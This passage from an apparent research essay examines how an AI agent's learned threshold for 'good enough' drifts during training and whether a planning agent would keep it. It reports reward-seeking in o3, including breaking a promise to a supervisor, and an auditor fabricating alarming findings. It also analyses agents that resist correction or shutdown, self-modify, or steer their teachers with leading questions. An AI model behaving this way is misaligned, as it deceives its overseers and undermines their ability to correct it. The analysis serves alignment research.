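If the reward equals the quality of the program and doesn't penalize revising, training makes revision more likely whenever revising tends to improve the score. A model that learned from the recordings to submit at 0.7 then learns to keep revising until it reaches 0.8, then 0.9, and so on until it can't do any better, because nothing in the reward refers to 0.7.

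If training takes the effort of searching into account, it can move a threshold in either direction. In the earlier television problem, where each visit to a shop costs 15, suppose two agents have learned limits of 850 and 700 from different people. Including visits, the first spends about 800 on average and the second about 837. The best limit is 789, so training both agents to minimise total spending lowers the first agent's limit, making it more demanding, and raises the second's, making it less demanding.

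### Scoring each answer against its group

A popular training method seems to build in a rising bar. In group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the model writes several answers to the same question and the program compares each answer's reward with the group's average:

$$\text{advantage}_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{standard deviation}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

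Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. As the model improves, the same score can therefore go from good to bad:

| Stage of training | Scores in the group | Average | Advantage of an answer scoring 0.7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 0.5, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7 | 0.6 | +1.41 |
| Later | 0.7, 0.8, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.8 | −1.41 |

Subtracting the average, or any other baseline that doesn't depend on the particular answer, leaves the goal of training unchanged, even though the average resembles an aspiration level that follows the agent's own results. Suppose the model is equally likely to give an answer that scores 0.9 or one that scores 0.7. Without a baseline, training pushes towards the better answer with a strength of 0.9 and towards the worse one with a strength of 0.7, a net push of 0.2 towards the better answer. With a baseline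 of 0.8, training pushes towards the better answer and away from the worse one, each with a strength of 0.1. Because there are only two answers, pushing away from the worse one means pushing towards the better one, so the net push is again 0.2.

The general proof is short. Let π(a) be the probability of answer a and b the baseline. The baseline's average contribution to the update is

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,b\,\nabla\log\pi(a)=b\,\nabla\sum_a\pi(a)=b\,\nabla 1=0$$

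because the probabilities always add up to 1. Engineers subtract a baseline because it makes the updates less noisy. In GRPO, each answer also contributes to its own group's average, which makes the average update slightly smaller but doesn't change its direction.

Dividing by the standard deviation changes the objective by giving more weight to questions whose scores are close together. For questions with a pass-or-fail reward, GRPO with large groups in effect maximises 2 arcsin √p instead of p, where p is the chance of passing. Both are highest when p is 1, so the model is still a maximiser.

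A designer therefore can't create a satisficer by fixing the baseline. If the baseline stays at 0.7, the answer scoring 0.9 gets a push of 0.2 and the one scoring 0.7 gets none, so the net push towards the better answer is still 0.2. The threshold rises because the better answer earns a higher score.

### Capping the reward

The designer can remove that difference by capping the reward at 0.7, so that better answers earn no more. Here is how a cap changes the advantages in a group of four:

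| Score | Advantage without a cap | Score after the cap | Advantage with the cap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | −1.34 | 0.6 | −1.73 |
| 0.7 | −0.45 | 0.7 | +0.58 |
| 0.8 | +0.45 | 0.7 | +0.58 |
| 0.9 | +1.34 | 0.7 | +0.58 |

With the cap, training encourages the answer that scored 0.7 as much as the two better ones, instead of discouraging it. Once every answer in a group scores at least 0.7, all the capped scores equal their average, so every advantage is zero and the question no longer affects the model. The group's average still acts as a moving bar, but it can't rise above 0.7.

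When the scores are noisy, a cap greatly weakens the upward pressure but doesn't remove it. If the grader's errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1, an answer whose true quality equals a cap of 0.7 will score below the cap half the time, so the model gains from a safety margin. Raising the true quality from 0.7 to 0.8 increases the average capped score by about 0.032, and raising it to 0.9 adds another 0.007. Without a cap, each of these improvements would add 0.1.

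GRPO's division by the standard deviation makes this worse. If three answers reach the cap and the fourth scores 0.699, the advantages are +0.58 and −1.73, the same as if the fourth had scored 0.6. A designer who wants small shortfalls to matter less would have to leave out the division.

The cap also needs a stable scale. If developers retrain the reward model on new comparisons and all its scores rise by 0.2, answers that used to score 0.5 will pass.

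### When the reference point does matter

Some moving reference points do change what training maximises. Developers often penalise a model for departing from a reference model, usually the version from which training started. If the size of the penalty is β, the best the new model can do is to give each answer a probability proportional to

$$\text{probability under the reference model}\times e^{\,r/\beta}$$

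This formula has a definite stopping point, even if the reward has no cap. But developers sometimes run several rounds of training and use the result of each round as the reference model for the next. The table shows what happens if β is 0.05 and the original model gives four answers with equal probability:

| Score of the answer | One round, no cap | Two rounds, no cap | One round, capped at 0.7 | Two rounds, capped at 0.7 |
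| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 0.2% | 0.0% | 4.3% | 0.6% |
| 0.7 | 1.6% | 0.0% | 31.9% | 33.1% |
| 0.8 | 11.7% | 1.8% | 31.9% | 33.1% |
| 0.9 | 86.5% | 98.2% | 31.9% | 33.1% |

Resetting the reference model lets the pressure accumulate until only the best answer is left, unless there is a cap. With a cap, more rounds remove the unacceptable answer and leave the acceptable ones in their original proportions, which is how a satisficer should behave.

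KTO, a method that Ethayarajh and colleagues published in 2024, has a different kind of moving reference point. It trains on single answers that people have labelled good or bad, and borrows from Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory the idea that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. Each answer has an implied reward r, the logarithm of how many times more likely the model is to give it now than before training. The reference point z is the average of this quantity over the model's own answers, so it starts at zero and rises as the model moves away from where it began. In the simplest version, the value of a good answer is

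$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r-z)}}$$

Suppose the model has become 20 times more likely to give a certain good answer, so that r is 3. If z is 0, the curve is almost flat at that point and training has little further effect on the answer. If z rises to 3, the answer is on the steepest part of the curve, and training pushes more than five times as hard to make it even more likely. But z only measures how far the model has moved, and a good answer keeps its label however high z goes, so a rise in z doesn't mean that KTO has become stricter about quality. A successor, *Binary Classifier Optimization* (Jung and colleagues, 2024), replaces z with a running average of the implied rewards of good and bad answers, and a rise in that average doesn't mean stricter standards either.

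In ReST (reinforced self-training), which Gulcehre and colleagues introduced in 2023, a model generates many outputs, a filter keeps those whose scores meet a threshold, and the model trains on them. The designers then deliberately raise the threshold and repeat the process. If four answers scoring 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 are equally common and the threshold is 0.7, the model learns to give each of the top three a third of the time. Filtering again at 0.7 changes nothing, but raising the threshold to 0.8 and then 0.9 leaves only the best answer. A filter that always keeps the better half of the outputs has the same effect, without anybody choosing a higher threshold.

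ReST's designers raise its threshold to get better translations, so the rise isn't drift. *Beyond Human Data* (Singh et al., 2023) later dropped the rising filter and accepted any correct solution to a maths or programming problem.

In current practice, task difficulty tends to rise, rather than the threshold. A model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a question when every attempt earns the same reward, so developers look for questions with mixed results. *OriGent* (2026), which describes training hardware-engineering agents, started with 8,199 candidate tasks and had a language model attempt each one four times. The model had solved each of the 2,163 tasks kept after filtering no more than twice. *SLAI T-Rex-V2* (2026), which covers operations research problems, samples questions less often during training once they become easy for the model. The first "easy" labels appeared at update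 69, and in the last ten of the 200 updates, an average of 14.5 questions per batch were labeled easy.

A correct answer still gets full marks under this kind of selection, but the model trains less and less on problems where a quick attempt is enough. It might learn that extra work usually helps and then do too much on easy problems, although neither project tested for this.

### Raters who get used to better answers

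Human raters can raise a learned threshold without any change to the algorithm. As a model improves, its answers become unlike those its reward model learned from, so developers collect new ratings. Touvron and colleagues did this in weekly batches for *Llama 2* (2023), using their latest models. If raters reject the worst fifth of whatever they see, their threshold rises as the answers improve. When scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, raising the average from 2 to 3 raises the threshold from about 1.16 to 2.16. The new reward model learns this higher threshold from the ratings and is then used to train the next version.

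Experiments outside AI training provide good evidence that people's categories shift like this. Levari and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed people a long series of dots from purple to blue and asked whether each one was blue. When blue dots became rare, people began to call purplish dots blue, even when the experimenters warned them and paid them to be consistent. In other experiments, people started to see neutral faces as threatening when threatening faces became rare, and harmless research proposals as unethical when unethical ones became rare. As bad answers disappear, raters who look for them may likewise start rejecting mediocre ones.

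Developers can check for this by including the same old answers in every batch. If raters accept 80 per cent of these answers at first and 60 per cent a few months later, their standard has risen. If the answers all have similar scores, the threshold has risen by about 1 point on the scale of the earlier Bradley–Terry examples. Before subtracting this rise from the new threshold, developers should check whether the raters have become stricter out of habit, which is worth correcting, or have learned to spot real faults, which is not.

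Comparisons avoid this kind of drift, but they give the model no stopping point. If raters always compare two answers from the newest model, one answer always loses, even if it would have beaten everything the model wrote a year earlier.

### Drift within a long task

An agent's standards can also appear to change during a single task, while its weights stay the same. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested two small language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, on simple balancing tasks. In the easiest task, the model had to keep a measurement close to a target while random events pushed it up and down. Another task had two such measurements, each with its own target. The program reported the reward to the model after every step, and the reward fell if a measurement went too far above or below its target. Each model did ten runs of 100 steps on each task.

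Both models mostly succeeded with one target. With two, they often started well and then pushed one measurement far beyond its target while neglecting the other. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept both measurements within about 10 of their targets for 40 steps, then began adding 3 or 4 to one of them at almost every step. By step 98, that measurement was 229 too high. In another run, the model added 15 at step 31, 20 at step 32 and 25 at step 33. By step 99, it was adding 325 at a time to a measurement already more than 10,000 above its target.

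The models also had trouble when more of each goal was always better but with diminishing returns, so dividing effort between two goals worked better than pursuing one. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku split its effort fairly evenly at first, but by step 11 it was putting everything into one goal, and it did so until the end. Telling the models to balance the goals helped considerably, but some runs still failed.

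Pihlakas and Kuriakose compare these failures to runaway maximisation and suggest that the models fall back on it when confused, but the models weren't maximising their reward, which fell as they overshot. A sequence such as 15, 20, 25 looks more like a model continuing a pattern in its own earlier actions, which is another of Pihlakas and Kuriakose's hypotheses. *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, a longer account of the work by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, adds that some runs stayed on target to the end, and that in one run the model stopped correcting both measurements. A model whose threshold had simply risen would have held the measurements at a new, higher level, but the failed runs didn't settle at any level.

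Studies of goal drift test whether an agent sticks to its instructions under pressure. *Technical Report* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) tested four language models, each managing a simulated investment fund. The instructions told each model either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Emails and news stories then argued for the opposite goal. The drift score measures how much the share of the budget spent on suitable investments fell, compared with a run without such pressure. With brief instructions, models told to pursue profit had scores between 0.51 and 0.93 over 30 steps, while those told to reduce emissions had scores between 0.25 and 0.37. More emphatic instructions reduced drift for every model, and the best agent kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting.

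These agents drifted further from profit than towards it, which is evidence against a general tendency to maximize profit. The study also measured changes between two goals, not changes in how much of one goal was enough. In one version, which comes closer to a threshold, the agent had to pursue a temporary goal, such as increasing the fund's value to $5 billion, and then return to its main goal of reducing emissions. The longer the temporary phase lasted, the worse the agents were at switching back.

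Newer models drift much less. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the 30-step test with eight models, and all except GPT-4o mini showed practically no drift. But when the newer models took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted, several continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. In the version with a temporary goal, many models that took over invested new money correctly but didn't sell the unsuitable shares they had inherited. So a model can keep its own standard for a long time and still adopt a different one from the history it reads. An agent that reads a long history of over-thorough work might also become over-thorough.

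Agents are sometimes too thorough in practice. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes a search agent that identified the actress it needed in its first search, then ran three more searches about the same film. In a team of agents, a checker repeatedly rejected answers that already met the requirements. Shen and colleagues trained a separate agent to watch for such problems and intervene. With about one intervention per task, it raised average performance on seven question-answering tests by 6.66 points, without retraining the agent it supervised.

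### Drift across training

To find out whether training changes a model's standards, researchers have to compare versions of it from different points in the same training run. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) compares four versions of OpenAI's model o3 from a run that included no safety training. It tests whether the model increasingly did what it believed its grader would reward, even against the wishes of its users or developers.

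Users, developers and graders usually want the same thing, which makes it hard to tell whose preferences a model follows. The researchers therefore trained copies of each version on invented documents in which these groups disagreed. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred single quotation marks in computer code and users preferred double ones. Another copy's documents reversed these preferences. Any difference in how the two copies write code shows whose preference the model follows. Testing three such style features, with six pairings of authorities and both directions, took 36 copies of each version.

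Later versions sided more with the grader on average across 14 coding tests. The increase was clear on two of the four main tests, and results were mixed on the other two. Pairings without the grader, such as users against developers, changed much less, so the later versions hadn't just become more responsive to the documents in general.

Another experiment set honesty against finishing the task. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool, and then found that it needed the tool. A late version broke its promise 87 per cent of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9 per cent when they said it rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent.

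The effect may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a course project, applied the same method to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find the effect. One failed replication on a different model doesn't overturn the result for o3, but it suggests the outcome depends on the model or on how its developers trained it.

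The o3 result suggests that continued training is more likely to replace a learned threshold than to raise it steadily. Suppose users have taught a model that 0.7 is enough. If the model comes to care mainly about the grader and believes that 0.9 earns more reward, it will aim for 0.9. If it believes that the reward stops increasing at 0.7, the same disposition will keep it at 0.7. A threshold can also rise in a model that doesn't think about its grader. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reasoning about what will earn reward from merely behaving in an unintended way that earns it. His example is a simulated boat that scored points by spinning in circles without any concept of reward.

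### Which habits training spreads

A more general approach is to ask which of a model's habits become more common at each step of training. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows an equation that the geneticist George Price developed for evolution:

$$\text{change in the trait}=\text{Cov}(\omega,s)$$

Here s is how strongly a response shows the trait, and ω is the factor by which the training step multiplies that response's probability. A trait spreads if training makes the responses that show it more likely, whether or not the trait itself earned the reward.

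The equation can be applied to stopping. Suppose that half of a model's attempts stop at the first acceptable version and the other half keep improving it. For simplicity, let each training step multiply the probability of an attempt by its reward divided by the average reward:

| What the reward measures | Reward for stopping | Reward for continuing | Share that continues after one step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
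| Quality | 0.70 | 0.90 | 56.3% |
| Quality, capped at 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 50.0% |
| Chance of passing a test | 0.95 | 0.99 | 51.0% |
| Chance of passing, minus 0.05 for extra work | 0.95 | 0.94 | 49.7% |

A pass-or-fail test caps the score at a pass, but if extra work makes passing more certain, training still slowly makes continuing more common. A small penalty for the extra work reverses this, and a larger one could push the threshold below what people want.

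*Trait Hitchhiking* uses a toy model in which the rewards stay the same but the trait's relationship to them varies. The reward rose identically each time, while the trait changed differently. Developers who watch only the reward could therefore miss a change in when their model stops.

Teun van der Weij and colleagues developed a broader framework in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) and tested it on several training set-ups. It predicts that if the same amount of training covers more varied tasks, strategies that work everywhere, such as seeking reward, will gain on those that suit particular tasks. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model, in which enough variety lets reward-seeking take over even if it starts out very rare.

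By the same reasoning, "keep improving" might become more common relative to "stop at 0.7", because it does well on any task where more work helps. How far it spread would depend on how many tasks had caps or penalized effort. Developers can use the framework to calculate this for their own training runs, but neither work reports doing so for a stopping point.

### Measuring the threshold itself

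No published study seems to have measured a learned aspiration level at successive points in a training run, though some experiments come close. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour, which requires a standard for when to report a problem. When the reward depended on how worrying the findings were, the auditor learned to manufacture alarming ones. Rosu and Wang then had a judge compare pairs of investigations, and used models without hidden bad behaviour for half of the training. The auditor improved over three passes through the data, while its score for avoiding false alarms stayed above 99 per cent. This is evidence that a standard can stay steady while performance improves, provided training includes cases where the right response is to do nothing. However, deciding when to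 report a problem is different from deciding when a result is good enough.

*CO-GRAFT* (Selvendran, 2026) studies agents that search for information and must decide when to stop and answer. The method divides four functions, including the decision to stop, between an agent from before reinforcement learning and one from after it. Comparing all 16 combinations shows how much each function contributes to the gain in accuracy. The comparison doesn't measure when the agent stops, so an agent that learned to stop sooner and one that learned to search longer could get the same score.

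A single measurement can show that a model's threshold for "good enough" fits the task badly, but not whether that threshold has drifted. *SimulCost* (2026) asked language models to choose settings for physics simulations, where finer settings give more accuracy but require more computation. Some models stopped too early, while others chose settings far finer than the task required, especially on easy problems. For one setting, Llama-3-70B picked 1.5 in all 134 cases, although 1.0 was right for 87 per cent of them. The models seem to have relied more on habits from earlier training than on the requirements of the task, but the results don't show when they acquired those habits.

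A direct test would have to separate a model's threshold from its skill. A coding model whose first drafts used to score 0.7 and now score 0.9 will submit better programs even if it would still accept 0.7. Researchers could show every version of the model the same unfinished programs, of known quality, and let it either submit each one or revise it for a fixed penalty. The quality at which it submits half the time is its effective threshold. If its chance of submitting rises with quality along roughly a logistic curve with s = 0.05, 100 decisions close to the threshold would locate it to within about 0.02. Repeating the test every few hundred updates, in one run with a capped reward and another without, would show whether the threshold moves and whether the cap prevents that.

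## Whether an agent would keep the threshold it learned

Training can change an agent's threshold without the agent choosing it. An agent that can plan might also change the threshold deliberately, by rewriting its own program, handing its work to a successor or influencing the people it learns from.

### Why a satisficer might turn into a maximiser

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, argued in 2011 that a satisficer able to modify itself would tend to become a maximiser. His satisficer has a score, such as the number of paperclips it makes, and is content with any plan whose expected score reaches a target. With a target of 9, it can stop once it is 90 per cent sure of having made ten paperclips. The argument has four steps:

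1. The satisficer can turn itself into a maximiser of the same score.
2. A maximiser always takes the decision with the highest expected score, and a satisficer sometimes doesn't. The expected score is therefore at least as high with a maximiser in charge.
3. If the satisficer has a plan that reaches the target, becoming a maximiser must reach it too.
4. The plan may be complicated while the rewriting is simple, in which case becoming a maximiser is the easier way to reach the target.

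Armstrong concluded that unless designers ban every version of this move, they should assume that satisficers are about as dangerous as maximisers.

He allowed that the second step might fail if other agents punish an agent for being a maximiser. The step also assumes that maximising takes no extra resources and that the maximiser predicts results at least as well as the satisficer. It is also only about the score. In the earlier example with outputs A, B and C, the maximiser chose C, which was the least acceptable output but scored above 0.6. A satisficer with that threshold would therefore count the maximiser as an adequate replacement.

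The fourth step is the weakest. The first three show that becoming a maximiser is acceptable to a satisficer, but so is any other action that reaches the target. The satisficer has a reason to prefer switching only if it also prefers less effort and switching takes less effort than reaching the target without switching. An agent already on course to reach its target has no need to switch.

### The game show

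A reader of Armstrong's argument replied with a case in which the agent does need to switch. An agent with a target of 9 paperclips appears on a game show whose rules it knows in advance. If it loses an opening coin toss, it gets 8 paperclips. If it wins, it is offered 9, and if it refuses those it gets 10.

As a satisficer, the agent would accept the 9, so before the toss it expects an average of 8 and 9, or 8.5. A maximiser would hold out for the 10 and expects 9. The agent therefore misses its target as a satisficer but would meet it by becoming a maximiser.

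The difficulty arises because the agent applies the same target again after the toss. If it could choose a plan beforehand and stick to it, it would plan to refuse the 9 and wouldn't have to rewrite anything. A SatisfIA agent would get the same result by moving its target to 10 after a win and 8 after a loss. Both would act like maximisers here, but only because the target of 9 is the highest average achievable in this game. With a target of 8.5, accepting the 9 would be enough.

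A satisficer with a target of 10 would also refuse the 9, so the agent does not have to become a maximiser. The example gives it a reason to raise its threshold by 1, which is a much smaller change than removing the threshold. An agent could have the same reason to raise a learned threshold if it used the standard that people apply to single results as a target for the average.

### Capping outcomes or capping the average

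Armstrong's satisficer stops caring about improvements once the average reaches 9. A designer could instead cap each outcome, so that any number of paperclips above 9 counts as 9. The two rules treat the same plans differently:

| Plan | Average number of paperclips | Average with each outcome capped at 9 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accept the 9 on the game show | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Refuse the 9 on the game show | 9 | 8.5 |
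| Make ten with a probability of 90% | 9 | 8.1 |
| Make 9 million with a probability of one in a million | 9 | 0.000009 |
| Make nine for certain | 9 | 9 |

With capped outcomes, the agent gains nothing by holding out for the 10, so it has no reason to change in the game show. It would also reject the one-in-a-million gamble, which an agent following the other rule would accept. But it is still maximising the capped average, so if it is 99 per cent sure of having made nine paperclips, it can always recount them to become a little surer.

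A designer could combine the two ideas by capping each outcome and accepting any plan whose capped average is high enough. The agent would then have no need to recount endlessly, but the game-show problem would return with smaller prizes. Suppose the target is 4 and the prizes are 2 for losing, then 5, then 8. A satisficer that accepts the 5 expects 3.5, while one that refuses it expects 5.

An upper limit changes the result more. If the agent accepts only plans that make between 8 and 11 paperclips on average, and a maximiser would make a million, becoming a maximiser is no longer acceptable. The limit doesn't help when a maximiser's result would also fall within the range, as on the game show. It also allows the agent to gamble between extremes whose average falls within the range, or to build a maximiser of something else, such as the probability that the final count is between 8 and 11.

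### Too many acceptable options

Armstrong later decided that the more basic problem with satisficers is that their behaviour is undefined. Suppose an agent needs an expected score of 0.5 and can press a button that makes one paperclip, worth 1. It could press the button, turn itself into a maximiser that presses the button, or seize the world's factories for some unrelated purpose and then press it. All these plans meet the target. The designer presumably wanted the agent to do the minimum necessary, but the rule doesn't require that.

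This objection is stronger than the original argument because it doesn't assume the agent has any goal beyond its target. It also shows why choosing at random among acceptable options may be unsafe. Suppose there are three possible outcomes, one that the agent can reach if it lets people switch it off and two that it can reach only if it stops them. It picks at random among the outcomes that meet its threshold. Averaged over every way of assigning three given scores to the three outcomes, it picks each outcome equally often, so it prevents the shutdown two times in three. If resisting made 999 outcomes possible instead of two, it would resist 99.9 per cent of the time.

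That calculation treats every assignment of scores as equally likely, which poorly describes scores that people have chosen or taught. It also assumes that the agent picks an outcome and then works out how to reach it. An agent that took random actions instead would rarely seize a factory.

Learning from people can help here if the agent learns how they act as well as their threshold. Someone who wants a paperclip presses the button, so a record of human behaviour shows both what people accept and which acceptable option they choose. An agent that drew its candidate plans from an imitation of that behaviour, and accepted the first that met its threshold, would seldom come across the plan involving the factories. It would lose this protection if it learned only the threshold and then searched all possible plans.

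### Judging a change by the old standard or the new one

Whether an agent would change its threshold also depends on how it evaluates the change. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) analyses agents that can change their utility function, which assigns a number to each possible outcome. For a threshold of 5, the utility could be 1 if the result is at least 5 and 0 otherwise.

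An agent that judges future results by the standard it will have at the time gains by lowering its threshold to zero, because every result then passes. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, a chess-playing agent finds a bug that lets it set its utility permanently to 1, after which it has no reason to play well. An agent that doesn't foresee how changing itself would affect its later behaviour is indifferent to making the change, so it might damage itself by accident.

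The safest of their agents foresees the effects of changing itself and judges them by its present standard. Their proof shows that if such an agent starts out choosing optimally, any changes it makes to itself will leave its behaviour optimal by the original standard. The agent wouldn't lower its threshold from 5 to 3, because its future self might then settle for a 3 or a 4.

The proof doesn't cover satisficers. It rules out harmful changes because they are worse than the best available choice, but a satisficer can accept something worse than the best. Even a maximiser of this pass-or-fail utility would not reliably resist a higher threshold. A future self with a threshold of 9 would still produce results of at least 5 whenever it succeeded, so the agent would object to a higher threshold only if aiming higher made a result below 5 more likely. It would prefer a higher threshold if that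 made such a result less likely.

Stable goals also don't prevent every kind of decline. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) describes a case in which the agent never modifies its goals, but the true score still falls because of the gap between a proxy and the real objective.

An agent that protects its present standard will resist correction, which is another drawback when the standard is supposed to be learned. If people decide that 5 was too high and that 3 is enough, the agent will try to keep 5. Everitt and colleagues point out that such an agent may even have an incentive to turn itself into one that no longer learns.

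### Steering the teacher

Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, studies agents that act on their values while still learning what those values should be. Such agents may try to influence what they learn, and the same problem can arise when an agent learns a threshold.

Suppose a robot has to repair a roof and doesn't know whether the household expects the repair to last five years or nine. It considers the two equally likely. A simple repair has a 90 per cent chance of lasting five years and never lasts nine. An ambitious repair has a 40 per cent chance of lasting nine years and otherwise fails at once. The robot's objective is to meet whichever threshold it ends up with.

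If it asks a neutral question and believes the answer, it will do the simple repair half the time and the ambitious one half the time, and succeed in 65 per cent of cases. But suppose a leading question, such as "Five years would be fine, wouldn't it?", always gets the answer yes:

| Question | Chance of meeting the threshold the robot ends up with | Chance of meeting the household's real threshold |
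| --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral | 65% | 65% |
| Leading | 90% | 45% |

The robot scores higher by its own measure if it asks the leading question, because the question persuades the household to accept an easier standard. It would ask the question even if preparing it took time and cut the chance of success for either repair by 10 percentage points, since it would still expect to succeed 80 per cent of the time.

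The robot may also avoid asking for the threshold. Suppose it can tell from the household's other repairs that the answer will be nine years, but it updates its threshold only when somebody tells it. If it asks, it has a 40 per cent chance of success. If it doesn't, it remains evenly split between the two thresholds and does the simple repair. It then gives half weight to that repair's 90 per cent chance of success, for a score of 45 per cent. The robot therefore scores better by not asking, but delivers a repair that it could have known was inadequate.

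A cruder robot would judge its future actions by its present, evenly split standard, and would avoid asking even when it had no idea what the answer would be. By that standard, the simple repair is worth 45 per cent and the ambitious one 40 per cent. Asking leads to each repair half the time, for an average of 42.5 per cent, so making the simple repair without asking looks better.

Armstrong gives two conditions for avoiding these problems. The agent must judge its future actions by the values it will have then, which deals with the crude robot. It must also be unable to change, on average, how likely it thinks each standard is to be correct:

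$$E\bigl[P(\text{nine years is right})\text{ after acting}\bigr]=P(\text{nine years is right})\text{ now}$$

A neutral question satisfies this condition when the answer is unknown, because the probability is equally likely to go from 0.5 to 0 or to 1. The leading question violates it because it always moves the probability to 0. The robot that can predict the answer also violates it, and should already have moved to nine years without asking.

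The equation must also hold given any other fact. In Armstrong's example, an agent thinks two aims are equally likely to be right, and will find out later which one is easy. It expects to make three units of whichever is easy, with a half chance that this is the right aim, so it expects a value of 1.5. If someone tells it that the right aim is the hard one, it will make only one unit and expect a value of 1. It would therefore avoid hearing this, although the news doesn't change how likely each aim is to be right. Armstrong didn't know how to build an agent that meets the full condition, and suspected that the condition might be too strict to be useful.

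### Making the agent indifferent

Armstrong also proposes a more direct remedy, which compensates the agent whenever people change its standard. If its utility changes from u to v, it receives

$$v-E(v\mid u\to v)+E(u\mid u\to u)$$

The second term subtracts what the agent expects to gain under the new standard, and the third adds what it would have expected to gain if the old standard had stayed.

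Suppose the robot is working to the five-year standard, with an expected success of 0.9, and the household switches it to nine years, where it can expect 0.4. Its utility is now v − 0.4 + 0.9, which is 1.5 if the repair lasts nine years and 0.5 if it doesn't. With a 40 per cent chance of success, the average is 0.9, the same as before, so the robot gains nothing by preventing the change. It still has a reason to attempt the ambitious repair, because success is worth 1 more than failure. Likewise, a robot with the nine-year standard expects 0.4 whether or not it persuades the household to lower the standard to five years.

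*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) applies a similar correction to a robot that is meant to give wristbands to adults at a concert and later serve drinks to anyone wearing one. Without the correction, the robot gives everyone a wristband, because this raises its expected total reward from about 0.50 to 0.99. The correction makes it give wristbands only to people who look old enough, and it still serves anyone who has one.

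Indifference has its own drawbacks. An indifferent robot has no reason to ask about the threshold, to look after the system that updates the threshold, or to make sure that any helper it builds can be corrected. Armstrong notes that it would also sacrifice anything it may value later for a tiny gain now. The roof robot might use up all the materials on a slightly better five-year repair even if it knew the household was about to ask for a nine-year one.

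The correction may not last. Armstrong and O'Rourke observe that an agent would lose nothing on average by deleting it. They suggest subtracting slightly less than the full value of the new goal, so that the agent has something to lose. That should make the correction more stable, but it also brings back a small incentive to steer towards an easier standard.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) takes a newer approach. Suppose the robot has the five-year standard and there is an even chance that the household will phone to change it to nine years. By the five-year standard, starting the repair at once is worth only 0.65, because the robot would switch to the riskier repair after a call. If the robot can disconnect the phone first, with a penalty of 0.05, doing so is worth 0.85, so an ordinary robot disconnects the phone.

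Hudson's method scores each action as if the robot could refuse the change without penalty. Starting at once then scores 0.90, and disconnecting the phone first scores 0.85. The robot also gets a small bonus, say 0.01, for accepting changes. It receives this score as soon as it chooses an action, and later rewards don't count, so its best choice is to start at once and take the call.

Hudson proves that the method doesn't reduce performance when nobody requests a change, and that it removes the incentive for deliberate self-modification. In one simulated grid, an agent on its way to a goal could be shut down through an authorised channel or an unauthorised one, and could disable either. Agents trained with Hudson's method usually disabled only the unauthorised channel and accepted shutdown through the authorised one, which agents trained in other ways almost never did. But the method doesn't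 strictly discourage blocking a change when doing so has no downside for the agent. The extension to successor agents also assumes a known list of the actions that would create an agent unwilling to accept changes.

### Fixing what counts as the answer

Another remedy is to define the threshold so that nothing the agent does can affect it. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) compares three instructions about a goal written on paper in an envelope. If the agent must pursue whatever somebody wrote there an hour ago, it can only find out what that was. If it must pursue whatever the envelope contains in an hour's time, it can write the goal itself. If it must pursue what people would have written had they never switched it on, writing its own note would not change its goal. For the roof robot, the threshold could be the answer the household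 would have given to a neutral question before the robot arrived.

This works only if designers can say precisely what the hypothetical answer is. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that an agent can almost certainly steer any learning process that people can modify while it runs. Designers must therefore either settle a lot in advance or leave some room for manipulation.

The choice is harder for thresholds because people's real standards change. Van Baal's shoppers raised their price limits after seeing expensive refrigerators, so an agent could make its job easier by showing a shopper the most expensive models first, after which the shopper would sincerely accept a higher price. Using only the shopper's original limit would prevent this, but it would also ignore anything the shopper had learned about the market. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compares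 eight ways of defining alignment when preferences can change, and finds that all of them either tend to cause unwanted influence or are too cautious.

### What depends on planning

A satisficer can choose to become a maximiser only if it can represent that option and predict how its future self would behave. It also needs this foresight in the game show, where it has to realise before the toss that it would later accept the 9, and to resist correction in order to protect its present threshold. A model whose threshold is only a tendency in its weights, and which never considers its own future standard, wouldn't do any of these things for the reasons given here. But any agent that searches widely for acceptable plans can run into the problem of undefined choice, even without this foresight.

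Steering the teacher doesn't require explicit planning either. Armstrong and colleagues used Q-learning to train agents in a small grid where an agent could ask its parents which career to pursue. Becoming a banker was worth 10, becoming a doctor was worth 1, and each step subtracted 0.1. When both parents would have said "doctor", the agent learned not to ask and went straight for the banker's money. It valued this at 4.9 because it still gave the two careers equal weight, but the result was worth −0.1 by the standard its parents would have given it. Going straight for the doctor's stethoscope would have earned 0.9 by that standard.

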